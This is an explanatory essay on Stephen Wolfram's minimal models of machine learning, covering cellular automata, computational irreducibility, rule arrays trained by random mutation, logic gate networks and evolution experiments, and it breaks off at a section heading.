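# Stephen Wolfram's minimal models of machine learning and his account of why neural nets work

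## What did Wolfram set out to explain, and what does one need to know to follow him?

Stephen Wolfram trained as a physicist, founded the software company Wolfram Research and created its program Mathematica. On 22 August 2024 he published a long essay on his website, *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning? Some Minimal Models*. His publishing house, Wolfram Media, released an e-book edition on 28 October 2025. In machine learning, engineers adjust a system until it fits a set of examples, instead of writing out the steps of the task themselves. The system is usually a neural network. Engineers know a great deal about how to build these networks, but Wolfram complains that nobody knows, at a fundamental level, why they work, or which parts of the usual design are essential and which are leftovers from the 1940s.

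Wolfram argues that training finds pieces of existing complicated behaviour that happen to give the wanted results, rather than building a mechanism. These pieces come from what he calls the computational universe, the space of all possible simple programs. He attributes both the success of training and the difficulty of explaining its results to computational irreducibility, the property of a process whose outcome cannot be found much faster than by running it. He thinks many processes have this property. He came to this view by replacing neural networks with far simpler systems, close relatives of cellular automata, and training those by random changes. His argument therefore draws on both machine learning and the study of simple programs, which are rarely combined, and it depends on computational irreducibility, whose standing is still disputed.

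### Neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers inside it. Its nodes, or "neurons", stand in layers, and values flow from one layer to the next. Each node multiplies every incoming value by a weight that belongs to that connection, adds up the products, adds one more number (the node's bias) and applies a fixed activation function φ to the total:

output = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

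A common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a node with inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and bias 0.3. The total is 0.3, and so is the output. With a bias of −0.3, the total would be −0.3 and the output 0. Without a function like ReLU between them, stacked layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

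Training means finding good weights and biases. The engineer starts from random ones, runs the network on examples with known answers, and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, typically the average squared difference. Gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Suppose a network has a single weight w and outputs w times its input, and the only example pairs the input 2 with the answer 6. At w = 1 the output is 2 and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so moving w downhill by one tenth of the slope's size raises it to 2.6 and cuts the loss to 0.64. One more step brings the loss to about 0.03. Real networks can have billions of weights or more, and backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute all the slopes at once, reusing intermediate results instead of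 testing each weight separately.

Wolfram begins with a network of this ordinary kind, with about 100 weights and biases, and successfully trains it to reproduce a function of one variable that has a few sudden jumps. When he repeats the training with different random numbers, he gets a different network each time, and plots of the values inside always look complicated.

People want a network to fit its examples and also to generalise, that is, to give sensible outputs for inputs that were not among the examples, such as a photograph of an unfamiliar cat. Nothing in gradient descent guarantees this. In the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram trains a small network on one stretch of a smooth, wave-like curve. The network reproduces that stretch decently but goes wrong as soon as it has to continue the curve, and networks with different activation functions go wrong in different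 ways. An account of why neural nets work has to explain why large networks still generalise well enough on images and language to be useful, and why downhill steps through an enormous space of weights usually lead to ones that work well.

### Cellular automata and their rule numbers

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each with one of a few colours. At each step, one fixed rule updates every cell based only on the colours of nearby cells. The simplest, "elementary" kind has two colours, white (0) and black (1), and a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can take 2³ = 8 combinations of colours. A rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

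Wolfram numbers them by reading the eight assignments as a binary number. In the exact form that Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata*, gives, the new colour for neighbours a, b, c is the binary digit of the rule number at place 4a + 2b + c, counting places from zero at the right. The number 30 is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2, or 00011110 in binary, so rule 30 is this table:

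| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Start from a single black cell on an endless white row. The white cell to its left has the neighbourhood 001 and turns black. The black cell itself has 010 and stays black, and the white cell to its right has 100 and turns black. The new row is 111. Its neighbourhoods, from left to right, are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, and the table turns them into 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Two further steps by the same method give:

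```
step 0:          1
step 1:        1 1 1
step 2:      1 1 0 0 1
step 3:    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
step 4:  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The left edge soon shows some regularity, but the column under the original black cell, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, does not. Wolfram reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) that this column does not become periodic in its first billion steps, which contain 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones. For years his company used sequences from rule 30 as its source of random numbers.

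### Computational irreducibility

For some automata, a cell's later colour can be worked out without running every step. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) works through the example of Rule 102, which makes a cell black when exactly one of two cells, itself and its right neighbour, was black on the previous step. Logicians call this operation XOR. After two steps, three starting cells have entered the calculation, but the middle one enters twice and cancels out, so the result depends only on the first and third. The same cancellation happens each time the number of steps doubles. After 1,024 steps, a cell's colour is therefore the XOR of two starting cells, its own and the one 1,024 places to the right. Finding that colour by running the rule step by step takes 524,800 cell updates.

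No comparable shortcut is known for rule 30, although it differs by only one term from rule 150, which has one. If p, q and r are the three cells, rule 30 computes the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2. Rule 150 omits the product qr and can be solved completely with ordinary algebra. When rule 150 starts from one black cell, the colour of a cell next to the centre column at step n depends only on whether n, written in binary, ends in an even or odd number of zeros. The obvious way to find the nth cell in rule 30's centre column is to run the rule, which takes about n² cell updates.

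Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible when it has no real shortcut. In his 2002 book, *A New Kind of Science*, he defines this to mean that one cannot predict the system except by going through "almost as many steps of computation" as the system itself. But he holds that every irreducible process contains infinitely many pockets of reducibility, which are parts or aspects that a shortcut does predict. In Rule 30, for example, the diagonals on the left of the pattern become periodic, so one can predict cells near the left edge with little computation. The border between this orderly region and the disorder to its right drifts left by about 0.252 cells per step, at least over the first 100,000 steps or so. On Wolfram's view, the sciences work within such pockets, as when physicists describe a gas without following its molecules.

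Wolfram expects irreducibility to be common because it follows from a broader thesis, the Principle of Computational Equivalence. He treats every process as a computation that turns an input into an output, and the principle is that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. Predicting rule 30's behavior faster than the rule itself runs would require a more powerful kind of computation than rule 30 performs, and if the principle holds, no brain or machine is capable of one. The principle is a hypothesis. Wolfram concedes in *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View* (2017) that it "might not be true" and that rule 30 might be doing something fundamentally simpler than a hurricane does.

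### What is proved and what is conjectured

The firmest result is the proof by Matthew Cook, then Wolfram's employee, that rule 110 is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that any computer can. *Cellular Automata* (Bhattacharyya, 2004) summarises the proof. Rule 110 can imitate any "cyclic tag system", a simple scheme for rewriting strings of symbols, and a cyclic tag system can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The construction works because rule 110 produces distinct, modular structures that one can assemble. However, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in his 2002 *Book Review on A New Kind of Science* that one has to encode the imitated machine in an extremely complicated way, and that all the tiny universal machines then known had the same drawback. To Aaronson, the Principle of Computational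 Equivalence looked like conventional wisdom in theoretical computer science.

Universality is also not enough to establish irreducibility. It guarantees that some starting rows lead to questions that no general method can answer, such as whether a computation ever stops. Wolfram notes that it does not settle what happens from a particular starting row, or how long a particular result takes to compute.

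When Wolfram announced his prizes, nobody had even proved that rule 30 is universal, and he saw no obvious way to begin, since its pattern shows no parts of the kind Cook used. He offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column: whether it ever becomes periodic, whether black and white are equally frequent in the long run, and whether computing the nth cell takes effort at least proportional to n. The third question is a test of irreducibility, and Wolfram says only that he "strongly" suspects the answer is yes. He had tried statistical tests and had tried to train a neural network to predict the column, but found no regularity.

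Progress since then has been limited. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no column of the pattern ever settles into a single colour, but did not rule out any longer repeating cycle. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if fair coin flips set the colours of the starting row, the centre cell is black with probability one half at every later step, but this has no bearing on the pattern that starts from a single black cell.

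Wolfram has often been more confident than such results warrant. Later in the 2002 book he describes many of its systems as "no doubt computationally irreducible". He is more careful in the 2024 essay, writing that training ends up using "what we can expect to be" irreducible processes. That expectation may well be right, but it rests on the principle and on how the patterns look. He offers no proof for any of the systems he trains.

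### Is the notion precise enough?

*Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) objects that Wolfram never made clear what "as many steps" means, and tries several ways of making it exact. One is to read irreducibility as a form of the halting problem, the theorem that no single procedure can decide for every program and input whether the program will stop. This rules out a single method that predicts every case, but separate methods may still succeed on large classes of cases. A second reading, which Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye formalized, requires that no other method's computing time grows more slowly, and that every other method must pass through approximations of the same intermediate states. But growth rates determine which method is faster only in the long run, so a rival may still be faster over a finite stretch. On a third reading, prediction is "NP-hard", like finding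 the shortest tour through many towns, and good approximate answers to such problems are often easy to get. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility excludes only prediction that is exact, unlimited in time, or valid in all cases, which are standards no science meets anyway.

Wolfram's best example comes from Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who merged each block of cells into one larger cell. They found that patterns produced by rule 110, seen at this lower resolution, can follow a much simpler rule, such as rule 0.

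The objection is sound but limited, and Wolfram already grants much of it by allowing for pockets of reducibility. The coarse picture of rule 110 is rule 0, which turns every cell white at the first step. It is easy to predict because it leaves out nearly everything that made rule 110 interesting. The existence of some shortcut is therefore weak reassurance unless it predicts a feature somebody cares about. Wolfram raises much the same question about trained systems when he asks whether their pockets of reducibility correspond to things people can measure and want to know. Neither his principle nor his critic's analysis settles that in advance.

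### How Wolfram came to the models

Wolfram's interest in neural networks predates his work on cellular automata and partly led to it. Around 1980 he was building SMP, a forerunner of Mathematica, and wondered whether its exact matching of symbolic patterns could be made fuzzier and more like human thought. He simulated some neural networks but got no interesting results and found them too messy for the questions he had in mind. In 1981 he simplified them and arrived at cellular automata.

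In 1985 Wolfram tried again to connect the two, with a minimal automaton that could learn. Each position in the row had its own fixed rule. The experiments showed nothing like learning, and in 2024 he explained why the design was unfortunate. On his test problems, the choice of rule at each position must also be able to change from step to step, or the rules themselves must evolve.

By 2017, Wolfram had begun to think that neural networks get their power by sampling programs from the computational universe. In his retrospective that year, he called their widespread success "a spectacular endorsement" of his ideas, but noted that training does not reach far into that universe because it changes a network's numbers and not its structure. He did not yet see in detail how the sampling would work.

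Wolfram found the missing piece in early 2024 through what he calls a "throwaway experiment", part of an effort to understand how science relates to AI. He took a cellular automaton, changed single entries of its rule at random, and kept the changes that did not take the system further from a goal, such as a pattern that survives for a set number of steps and then dies out. To his considerable surprise, this worked. He presented the result as a model of evolution in *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, where he was already asking the same question about machine learning. The models he needed to answer it were, in his words, "embarrassingly close" to the one he had abandoned in 1985. The main change was to let each cell have its own rule at each step.

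## How does a rule array learn, and what did Wolfram's models learn?

### From weights to rules

Wolfram arrived at his models by removing features of an ordinary neural network one at a time and checking whether training still worked. The network of about 100 weights and biases was fully connected, so every neuron received a value from every neuron in the previous layer. It was close to the smallest network of its kind that could reproduce his function, which has sudden jumps. It still worked tolerably well when he rounded its weights to a limited set of levels.

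Next he removed most of the connections. In what he calls a mesh net, the neurons form a regular grid and each takes input from at most two others. A mesh net with about as many weights as the original learned the same function by the same kind of gradient descent, but smaller meshes did badly. ReLU worked poorly in the mesh, so he had to use ELU, a smoother activation function. All of a mesh's internal values can be drawn as a single picture, much like the history of a cellular automaton, but in this case the picture did little to explain how the net got its answer.

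His last step was to give up continuous numbers. A rule array is a grid like a cellular automaton's history, except that each cell at each step may use its own rule, chosen from a small set. These choices play the role of a neural network's weights. In the simplest arrays, each cell has two inputs from the row above, and its rule is either And, which gives 1 when both inputs are 1, or Xor, which gives 1 when exactly one is.

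### Training by single mutations

Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, but a choice between And and Xor is discrete, so there is no slope to follow. Wolfram therefore trains his arrays by trial and error. He runs the array on the training examples and computes the loss. Then he makes a point mutation, switching the rule at one randomly chosen entry, and computes the loss again. He undoes the mutation if the loss has gone up and keeps it otherwise, then tries another. Mutations that leave the loss unchanged are called neutral, and keeping them is important for training.

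A tiny made-up example, not taken from Wolfram, shows how this procedure can both succeed and fail. The array has three input bits, a, b and c. The left gate receives a and b, the right gate receives b and c, and a final gate combines their outputs. Each gate is either And or Xor, so there are eight possible arrays. The array should output 1 for the inputs 010 and 101 and 0 for the other six, and the loss is the number of wrong answers out of eight.

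| Left gate | Right gate | Final gate | Inputs that give 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | And | And | 111 | 3 |
| Xor | And | And | 011 | 3 |
| And | Xor | And | 110 | 3 |
| Xor | Xor | And | 010, 101 | 0 |
| And | And | Xor | 011, 110 | 4 |
| Xor | And | Xor | 010, 100, 101, 111 | 2 |
| And | Xor | Xor | 001, 010, 101, 111 | 2 |
| Xor | Xor | Xor | 001, 011, 100, 110 | 6 |

When every gate starts as And, the loss is 3. No single change lowers it, but switching the left gate to Xor keeps it at 3, so the procedure accepts this neutral mutation. Switching the right gate to Xor then solves the problem, bringing the loss to 0. Switching the final gate instead brings the loss to 2, but any single change from there raises it to 4, 6 or 3, depending on the gate. Escaping would require changing the right and final gates together. The procedure is equally likely to try either improvement first,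 and the same holds if it begins by switching the right gate, so half of all runs get stuck.

With only three gates there are few ways around an obstacle. Wolfram's arrays are far larger, and his runs usually reached their goal.

### What the arrays learned

Wolfram's first task for a rule array was to make a pattern that starts from one black cell survive for exactly 50 steps and then vanish. Each cell of the array could use one of two elementary rules, 4 or 146. Rule 4 keeps an isolated black cell and turns everything else white, while rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Random mutation found many different arrays that completed the task. A person could solve it by using rule 4 everywhere except in one cell, where rule 146 would erase the black cell at the right step. The mutations mostly led to more complicated behaviour that happened to end after 50 steps.

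In one run with And and Xor as the rules and a target lifetime of 30 steps, Wolfram tried 1,705 mutations, 780 of which went into the final array. The lifetime stayed level for long stretches while neutral mutations accumulated, and then jumped. He also reached 30 steps with a more restricted, layered array, in which all cells at a given step share one rule.

Wolfram represented numbers by position so that an array could compute a numerical function. The position of a single black cell in the top row stands for x, and the position of a black cell in the bottom row stands for f(x). The target was a step function, like the one he had given the neural networks, and the loss was the total error over all the examples. After 50,000 attempted mutations, the array came close to the target function. Wolfram reports that other random sequences of mutations produced different arrays that almost always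 computed the function accurately, though he does not say how many failed.

He then tested what such an array does with inputs that were not in its training data. Because the system is discrete, he could run every possible top row, including those with many black cells. The most common result was a blank row, meaning the computation died out before reaching the bottom. The next most common were the two outputs that stand for the function's values 0 and 1, followed by both at once. The result depended little on how many black cells the top row contained, and small changes to that row could alter the result with no visible pattern.

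Wolfram compares this to generalisation in neural networks, but the comparison is loose. His training examples covered all the rows with a single black cell, so he had no valid inputs left to test, and the other rows have no right answer. The test shows that an array trained on a few inputs strongly tends to give one of the outputs it was trained to give when it receives other inputs, but not that it can produce a correct answer it was never given.

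An And+Xor array can never output 1 when all its inputs are 0, because both rules give 0 when their inputs are 0, so every row produces only zeros. This excludes half of all Boolean functions, including Not. And+Xor arrays appear able to compute the rest. Using a solver for logical constraints, Wolfram found the smallest arrays for all the permitted functions of three inputs, some of which need 15 cells. Mutation also found working arrays for the functions he tried, but they were larger. Replacing the two rules with Nand, which gives 1 unless both inputs are 1, and First, which copies its first input, removes the restriction. He also evolved a "programmable" And+Xor array, which takes the description of a permitted function as part of its input and applies that function to the rest of the input.

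Three further experiments copied other kinds of neural network:

- **A majority-vote network.** Every node receives values from the whole previous layer and outputs whatever most of them are. Each connection either passes its value on or flips it, and training only chooses between the two. After 1,000 steps of mutation the network computed the step function without error.
- **An autoencoder.** This is a system that must compress its input and then restore it. Wolfram trained an array of rules 4 and 146 to reproduce a block of black cells of any width, which it did at least roughly. He then narrowed the array in the middle, and down to a certain width it still restored the block with reasonable probability.
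- **A tiny transformer.** Transformers are the networks behind large language models, which continue a sequence by predicting the next item. Wolfram's version encodes each item as a string of bits, combines selected bits with And and Xor, and feeds the results into a small network that scores each possible next item. Trained by mutations to all its parts, it continued a sine wave far beyond the training data. On a curve with a more complicated mathematical definition it failed, and different training runs gave different wrong continuations, many of them repeating cycles.

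These experiments show that very simple discrete parts and a crude search are enough for various small tasks. The transformer's failure on the harder curve also indicates a limit. Continuing that curve required finding the computation behind it, while a sine wave repeats and can be continued by copying.

### Looking for the best change

Trying mutations at random is wasteful, so Wolfram looked for a better way to choose them. A change map shows how altering each entry of an array on its own would change the result. In the three-gate example, the map for the trapped array with loss 2 has values of +2 for the left gate, +4 for the right gate and +1 for the final gate.

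Making such a map directly is slow. An array of n by n cells has n² entries, and testing each one means rerunning the whole array, which takes about n² cell updates. The full map therefore takes about n⁴ operations, or 810,000 for a 30 by 30 array, and every accepted change requires a new map. Backpropagation avoids this repeated work in neural networks because the effects of very small weight changes add together. Any interaction between two such changes is proportional to their product, which is small enough to ignore.

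The Boolean derivative of a function with respect to one of its inputs is 1 if flipping that input would change the output, and 0 if not. For x And y, the derivative with respect to x is y, since flipping x changes the output only when y is 1. For x Xor y, it is always 1. The same test applies to a cell's rule. Swapping And for Xor changes the cell's output unless both its inputs are 0. A chain rule combines these local results, so one can work back through the array from a wrong output cell to find the changes that would correct it.

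Unlike the effects of tiny changes, the effects of flips do not add up. In the solved three-gate array (Xor, Xor, And) with all inputs 0, the left and right gates both output 0. Flipping b changes both to 1, which changes the final output to 1. But a calculation that follows the route through only one of these gates wrongly finds no effect, because the And gate's other input is still 0. In other cases the routes give conflicting answers, and Wolfram takes the majority value. His backward maps nearly always differ from the direct ones in places but look similar overall. He expects them to be good enough for practical use but does not show an array trained with them.

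Other researchers had already developed a version of this idea for training. *Boolean Variation and Boolean Logic BackPropagation* (2023) defines a derivative that also records whether a change is from false to true or the reverse, and sends these signals back through the layers of a network. *BOLD* (2024) uses the method to train Boolean weights directly, whereas earlier methods adjusted hidden real-valued weights and rounded them. *Highly Efficient and Effective LLMs with Multi-Boolean Architectures* (2025) extends it to large language models. These networks have a more conventional layout than rule arrays, but they show that learning signals can travel backwards through Boolean operations.

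Learning can fail even with a perfect change map. Wolfram tried always making the best change on the map, which is the discrete equivalent of steepest descent. This worked when the goal was a pattern with a given lifetime, and it took a slightly more direct path than random mutation. When the goal was the step function, it quickly got stuck from almost every starting point and never reached a satisfactory solution.

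Wolfram points out that the map rates mutations one at a time, while getting unstuck might take several at once. That cannot be the whole explanation, because random mutation also makes one change at a time and still learned the step function. Random mutation probably succeeded because it accepts neutral changes and small improvements in no particular order, and so reaches arrays that a search for the biggest immediate gain misses. In the three-gate example, starting from And everywhere, no single change improves the loss, so a search that accepted only improvements could not make a first change.

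### Boolean networks of the 1980s

Others had trained networks of logic gates before Wolfram, though his essay does not mention their work and he finds it odd that nobody addressed such foundational questions long ago. Goudarzi, Teuscher and colleagues (2013), in *Learning, Generalization, and Functional Entropy in Random Automata Networks*, trace the idea to Alan Turing, who explored learning with Nand gates in 1948. In 1987 Stefano Patarnello and Paolo Carnevali trained Boolean networks by simulated annealing, a random search that accepts some changes for the worse, but fewer as it goes on. Such a search can leave the dead end in the three-gate example by first accepting a rise in the loss from 2 to 3. Two years later they used genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine a population of networks. Patarnello and Scarei (1989), in *Self-organizing boolean networks for speech recognition*,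 applied the annealing method to a simple task of recognising speech sounds and reported high accuracy.

Patarnello and Carnevali also measured generalisation in a way that Wolfram's rule-array experiments do not. They trained networks on a sample of the possible input combinations and measured how often a network that got the whole sample right also got all the other combinations right. Goudarzi and colleagues repeated this with networks of 50 two-input gates, on tasks such as deciding whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. The more inputs a task had, the smaller the share of combinations the network had to see before it got everything right. *Learning Complex Boolean Functions* reports very good generalisation from two other training algorithms, on problems that a compact Boolean network can describe. So networks of simple gates can generalise to inputs they were not trained on,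 at least on regular tasks.

### Can discrete learners be useful?

Wolfram hopes that models like his will become the basis for a new generation of practical machine learning. The best evidence on whether they could comes from differentiable logic gate networks, introduced in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022). The finished network consists only of two-input gates with fixed wiring, and training determines which of the 16 possible Boolean functions each gate computes.

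During training, however, the gates are continuous. Inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, with a·b standing in for And and a + b − 2ab for Xor. Each gate outputs a weighted average of all 16 functions. If a gate is half And and half Xor, with inputs 0.8 and 0.5, the two functions give 0.4 and 0.5, and the gate outputs 0.45. Since the weights can change by small amounts, gradient descent can adjust them. After training, each gate keeps only the function with the largest weight.

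Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, applied small trees of such gates across an image and reached 86.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with 61 million gates. The 2022 networks had reached 62%. A smaller version, with 80.17% accuracy, classified an image in 24 billionths of a second on a programmable chip. The gain is in running the network, and training still takes a lot of computation. Petersen and colleagues consider it infeasible to search directly over the choice of gates in a network with millions of gates, and *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) similarly describes evolved circuits as effective for small tasks but hard to scale.

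Gate networks also have scaling problems. An, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, found that the accuracy of randomly wired networks on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.6% with 4 layers to 47.9% with 150. An early gate in such a network influences nearly every output, so the corrections coming back from different outputs fade or cancel. With a new wiring that gives each output its own line of gates, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 56.5% over the same range of depths, and a wider network reached 59.6%. These figures are lower partly because the networks lack the image-scanning design of 2024.

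Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* that extra width also helps little by itself, because many of the added gates duplicate each other. Sending different images through different groups of gates raised accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, only from 10.55% to 13.35%. They acknowledge that gate networks still lag behind conventional ones and that building them at the scale of large language models remains challenging.

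The same technique works for cellular automata. Wolfram writes that methods such as backpropagation could not train a discrete automaton in which every cell follows one rule. He is right about the discrete rule itself, but in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) made the rule trainable by building it as a circuit of softened gates. Trained on all 512 possible neighbourhoods, their system learned the rule of Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, without error. In another experiment, it learned to turn a random grid into a checkerboard in 20 steps. After they removed the gates that did not affect the output, five remained, and this circuit also worked on a larger grid and repaired damage. The circuit that produced the outline of a lizard used 577 gates. Training was numerically unstable and needed much tuning, which Miotti and colleagues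 see as an obstacle to harder tasks.

Later work on automata includes *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), which describes circuits that assemble and repair themselves. *NCPU* (2026) puts a small neural network in every cell and trains it to add 8-bit numbers, with the carry travelling across the grid as a wave. *Emergent Models* (2026) trains the automaton's starting row to act as a program, and can leave the rule fixed. Its examples so far are minimal.

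Wolfram's hope has partly come true. Systems made entirely of simple discrete elements can do useful work very fast. But the large ones were trained using gradient descent on continuous approximations, a method his models were meant to avoid.

Search without gradients is still competitive with gradient training when the circuit is tiny. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) build monitors that read a few yes-or-no signals from inside a language model and combine them with logic gates, for example to detect unsafe behaviour. They built circuits in three ways for each of 24 tasks. A search through logical formulas gave the most accurate circuit on 12 tasks, simplifying an already trained classifier on 8, and gradient-trained gates on only 4. The chosen circuits averaged 3.5 gates and were right 80.49% of the time, against 81.66% for a monitor that used some 16,000 signals. But the circuits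 could use signals from every layer of the model and every word of the text, while the larger monitor used only one layer at the last word. When restricted to the same information, circuits of up to five gates from the formula search were 7.64 points less accurate than the larger monitor.

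## Why does random search succeed, and does that explain neural networks?

Random mutation worked better in Wolfram's experiments than one might expect. The number of possible rule arrays is astronomical, very few of them do a given task, and a search that never accepts a worse result can get trapped. Wolfram argues that even very simple programs behave in complex and varied ways, so many different programs come close enough to the kind of goal people set in machine learning. He also argues that because the programs are computationally irreducible, the effects of changing them look random, so at any point in a search some change will very probably allow further progress. A crude search can therefore reach one of the programs that work. He applies the same argument to biological evolution and to neural networks.

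Rule 30 and similar cellular automata make the claim about variety easy to accept. Wolfram's claim about randomness is more unusual, because he treats irreducibility, normally an obstacle to prediction, as the reason learning is possible. He first proposed this for evolution, and his experiments there are simple enough to test the claim.

### Evolving long-lived patterns

*Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, which the Wolfram Institute published in May 2024, models an organism's genes as the rule of a three-colour cellular automaton and the organism's body as the pattern that grows from a single coloured cell. Fitness is the number of steps before the pattern dies out, or zero if it never does.

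A cell and its two neighbours can take 3³ = 27 combinations of colours. Wolfram fixes one entry of the rule, so that three white cells always give white, which leaves 26 entries free to vary. Each of these can change to either of two other colours, so every rule has 52 possible point mutations. There are 3²⁶, or about 2.5 trillion, possible rules.

The search starts from the rule that turns everything white. It handles mutations as in the rule-array search, but the goal is the longest finite lifetime. Three of the runs reached lifetimes of 107, 162 and 723 steps, and progress again came in jumps. Wolfram also made 100 runs with different random mutations, and they kept producing longer-lived patterns, though sometimes only after a long wait.

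Neutral mutations matter here too. When Wolfram accepted only strict improvements, the search stopped after a single step. In one successful run, the final pattern used only 18 of the rule's 26 entries. Each of the other eight could have any of three values, so 3⁸ = 6,561 different rules grow the same pattern, and the search can move among them without making the result worse.

This wandering gives the search access to many more rules. A single rule has 52 neighbours, but changing one of the 18 used entries in any of the 6,561 equivalent rules can produce 36 × 6,561 = 236,196 different rules. Many of these will grow identical patterns, but others will differ because an altered pattern may use entries that the old one never did, so the values of those entries begin to matter.

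### How much does randomness help?

Wolfram attributes the success of random search to this abundance of directions combined with the apparent randomness of their effects. He tested the idea in a simple model, giving every point on a flat grid a random fitness and letting a search climb from point to point. The search soon got stuck, but in spaces with more dimensions it found a way up more easily.

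If the fitness of each of the current rule's n neighbours is an independent random draw, and the current rule is better than a fraction q of all rules, then the chance that none of its neighbours is better is qⁿ.

| Current rule is better than | Chance of being stuck with 4 neighbours | Chance of being stuck with 52 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of rules | 66% | 0.4% |
| 99% of rules | 96% | 59% |
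| 99.9% of rules | 99.6% | 95% |

Randomness and many directions therefore let a search find a good rule quickly, but not an exceptional one. Neutral mutations let it get somewhat further by adding neighbours. It can get much further only if good rules have unusually good neighbours, which means that fitness must not be random. Wolfram accepts this, writing that the landscape must also be regular enough for a search to navigate and that the best solutions must not be isolated. Irreducibility gives no reason to expect such regularity and is, if anything, a reason to doubt it.

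*Emergent Models* describes an experiment that kept the rule of Conway's Game of Life fixed and searched for starting positions of gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally, that would make the automaton do arithmetic. Picking positions at random worked almost as well as using a genetic algorithm, because a small shift in a glider's position did not produce a correspondingly small change in fitness. If the effects of changes are random, building on earlier progress has little advantage over guessing. Trying 40,000 sets of positions was enough to find programs that added or subtracted a fixed number, but a million were not enough to find one that added 1 to even numbers and subtracted 1 from odd ones.

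### Dead ends

Wolfram's later counts show how often a search can fail. In December 2024, in the Wolfram Institute's *Foundations of Biological Evolution*, he checked all of the roughly 2.1 billion relevant rules for two-colour automata in which a cell's next colour depends on itself and the two cells on each side. No single mutation of the all-white rule is useful, so he had to start from a rule with two entries already set.

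From there, evolution can produce 2,407 different patterns, and 984 of them (41%) are dead ends from which no accepted mutation leads to a longer life. Some of these dead ends are very short-lived. The longest-lived pattern lasts 308 steps. Wolfram counted 606,081 routes through the network of possible improvements, and only 1,260 of them (about 0.2%) lead to that pattern. Random mutations reach it even less often, in about 0.007% of runs.

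These figures do not fit Wolfram's statement that randomness will provide a way out "with overwhelming probability". He can reply that this space of rules is small, and he has evidence that a larger space helps. In the May essay he tried to evolve patterns that live exactly 50 steps. With three colours, most runs got stuck at a lifetime close to 50, even though many rules achieve exactly 50. With four colours, and about 10³⁸ possible rules, most runs succeeded. Longer lifetimes were harder to reach. In the rule spaces he could count, the number of rules with a given lifetime falls roughly as the lifetime to the power of −3.5, so doubling the lifetime makes suitable rules about 11 times rarer.

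The comparison supports the part of his argument about many directions, but it does not show that irreducibility contributes anything, because he did not compare irreducible systems with equally large systems that are easy to predict.

For the two-colour rules, Wolfram's exhaustive search confirms his view that the complexity of the longest-lived patterns comes from the task and the available rules, not from the route a random search takes. He checked every rule, and none produces a simpler pattern that lives as long.

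### Does the method of search matter?

Wolfram writes that irreducibility "levels the playing field" between search methods, so that even simple ones succeed. In the May essay he also evolved populations of up to 50 rules, splicing the beginning of one rule to the end of another, and saw no substantial difference from mutation alone.

Houghton (2025), in *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution*, tested this more systematically on the same three-colour automata. He kept a population of 100 rules in 25 groups of four. In each generation he removed the least fit group and replaced it with offspring of the fittest. Each entry in an offspring's rule came at random from one of its two parents, and the offspring then had a 75% chance of a mutation. A pattern still alive after 3,000 steps counted as immortal and got the lowest possible fitness.

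Houghton compared two ways of scoring a group. In the "breeding" version, its fitness was the sum of its members' lifetimes. In the "cooperation" version, it was the lifetime of its best member alone, so one successful rule protected the other three. He ran each version 100 times for 5,000 generations, and for comparison evolved 100 separate rules by mutation alone for four times as many generations. The figures are medians of the best lifetime in each run:

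| Method | Median best lifetime |
|---|---|
| Mutation only | 40 steps |
| Breeding | 48.5 steps |
| Cooperation | 149 steps |

In 18 longer runs of 12,500 generations, cooperation reached a median of 276.5. Longer breeding runs brought no improvement. The gap is larger than it looks, because in a sample of ten million random rules, lifetimes above 149 were about 13 times rarer than lifetimes above 48.5.

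Houghton attributes the difference to variety. In a typical breeding run, 97 of the 100 rules ended with the same lifetime of 52 steps. In a typical cooperation run, only 29 shared the leading lifetime of 167, and the rest of the population could keep exploring. He did not carefully tune either method, so the exact ratio may not mean much. But the rules were equally irreducible under every method, and the results still differed by a factor of three or more, so the choice of method matters more than Wolfram suggests. Wolfram's finding that breeding adds little holds up, but a method that preserves variety does far better.

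### Why the goal must be simple

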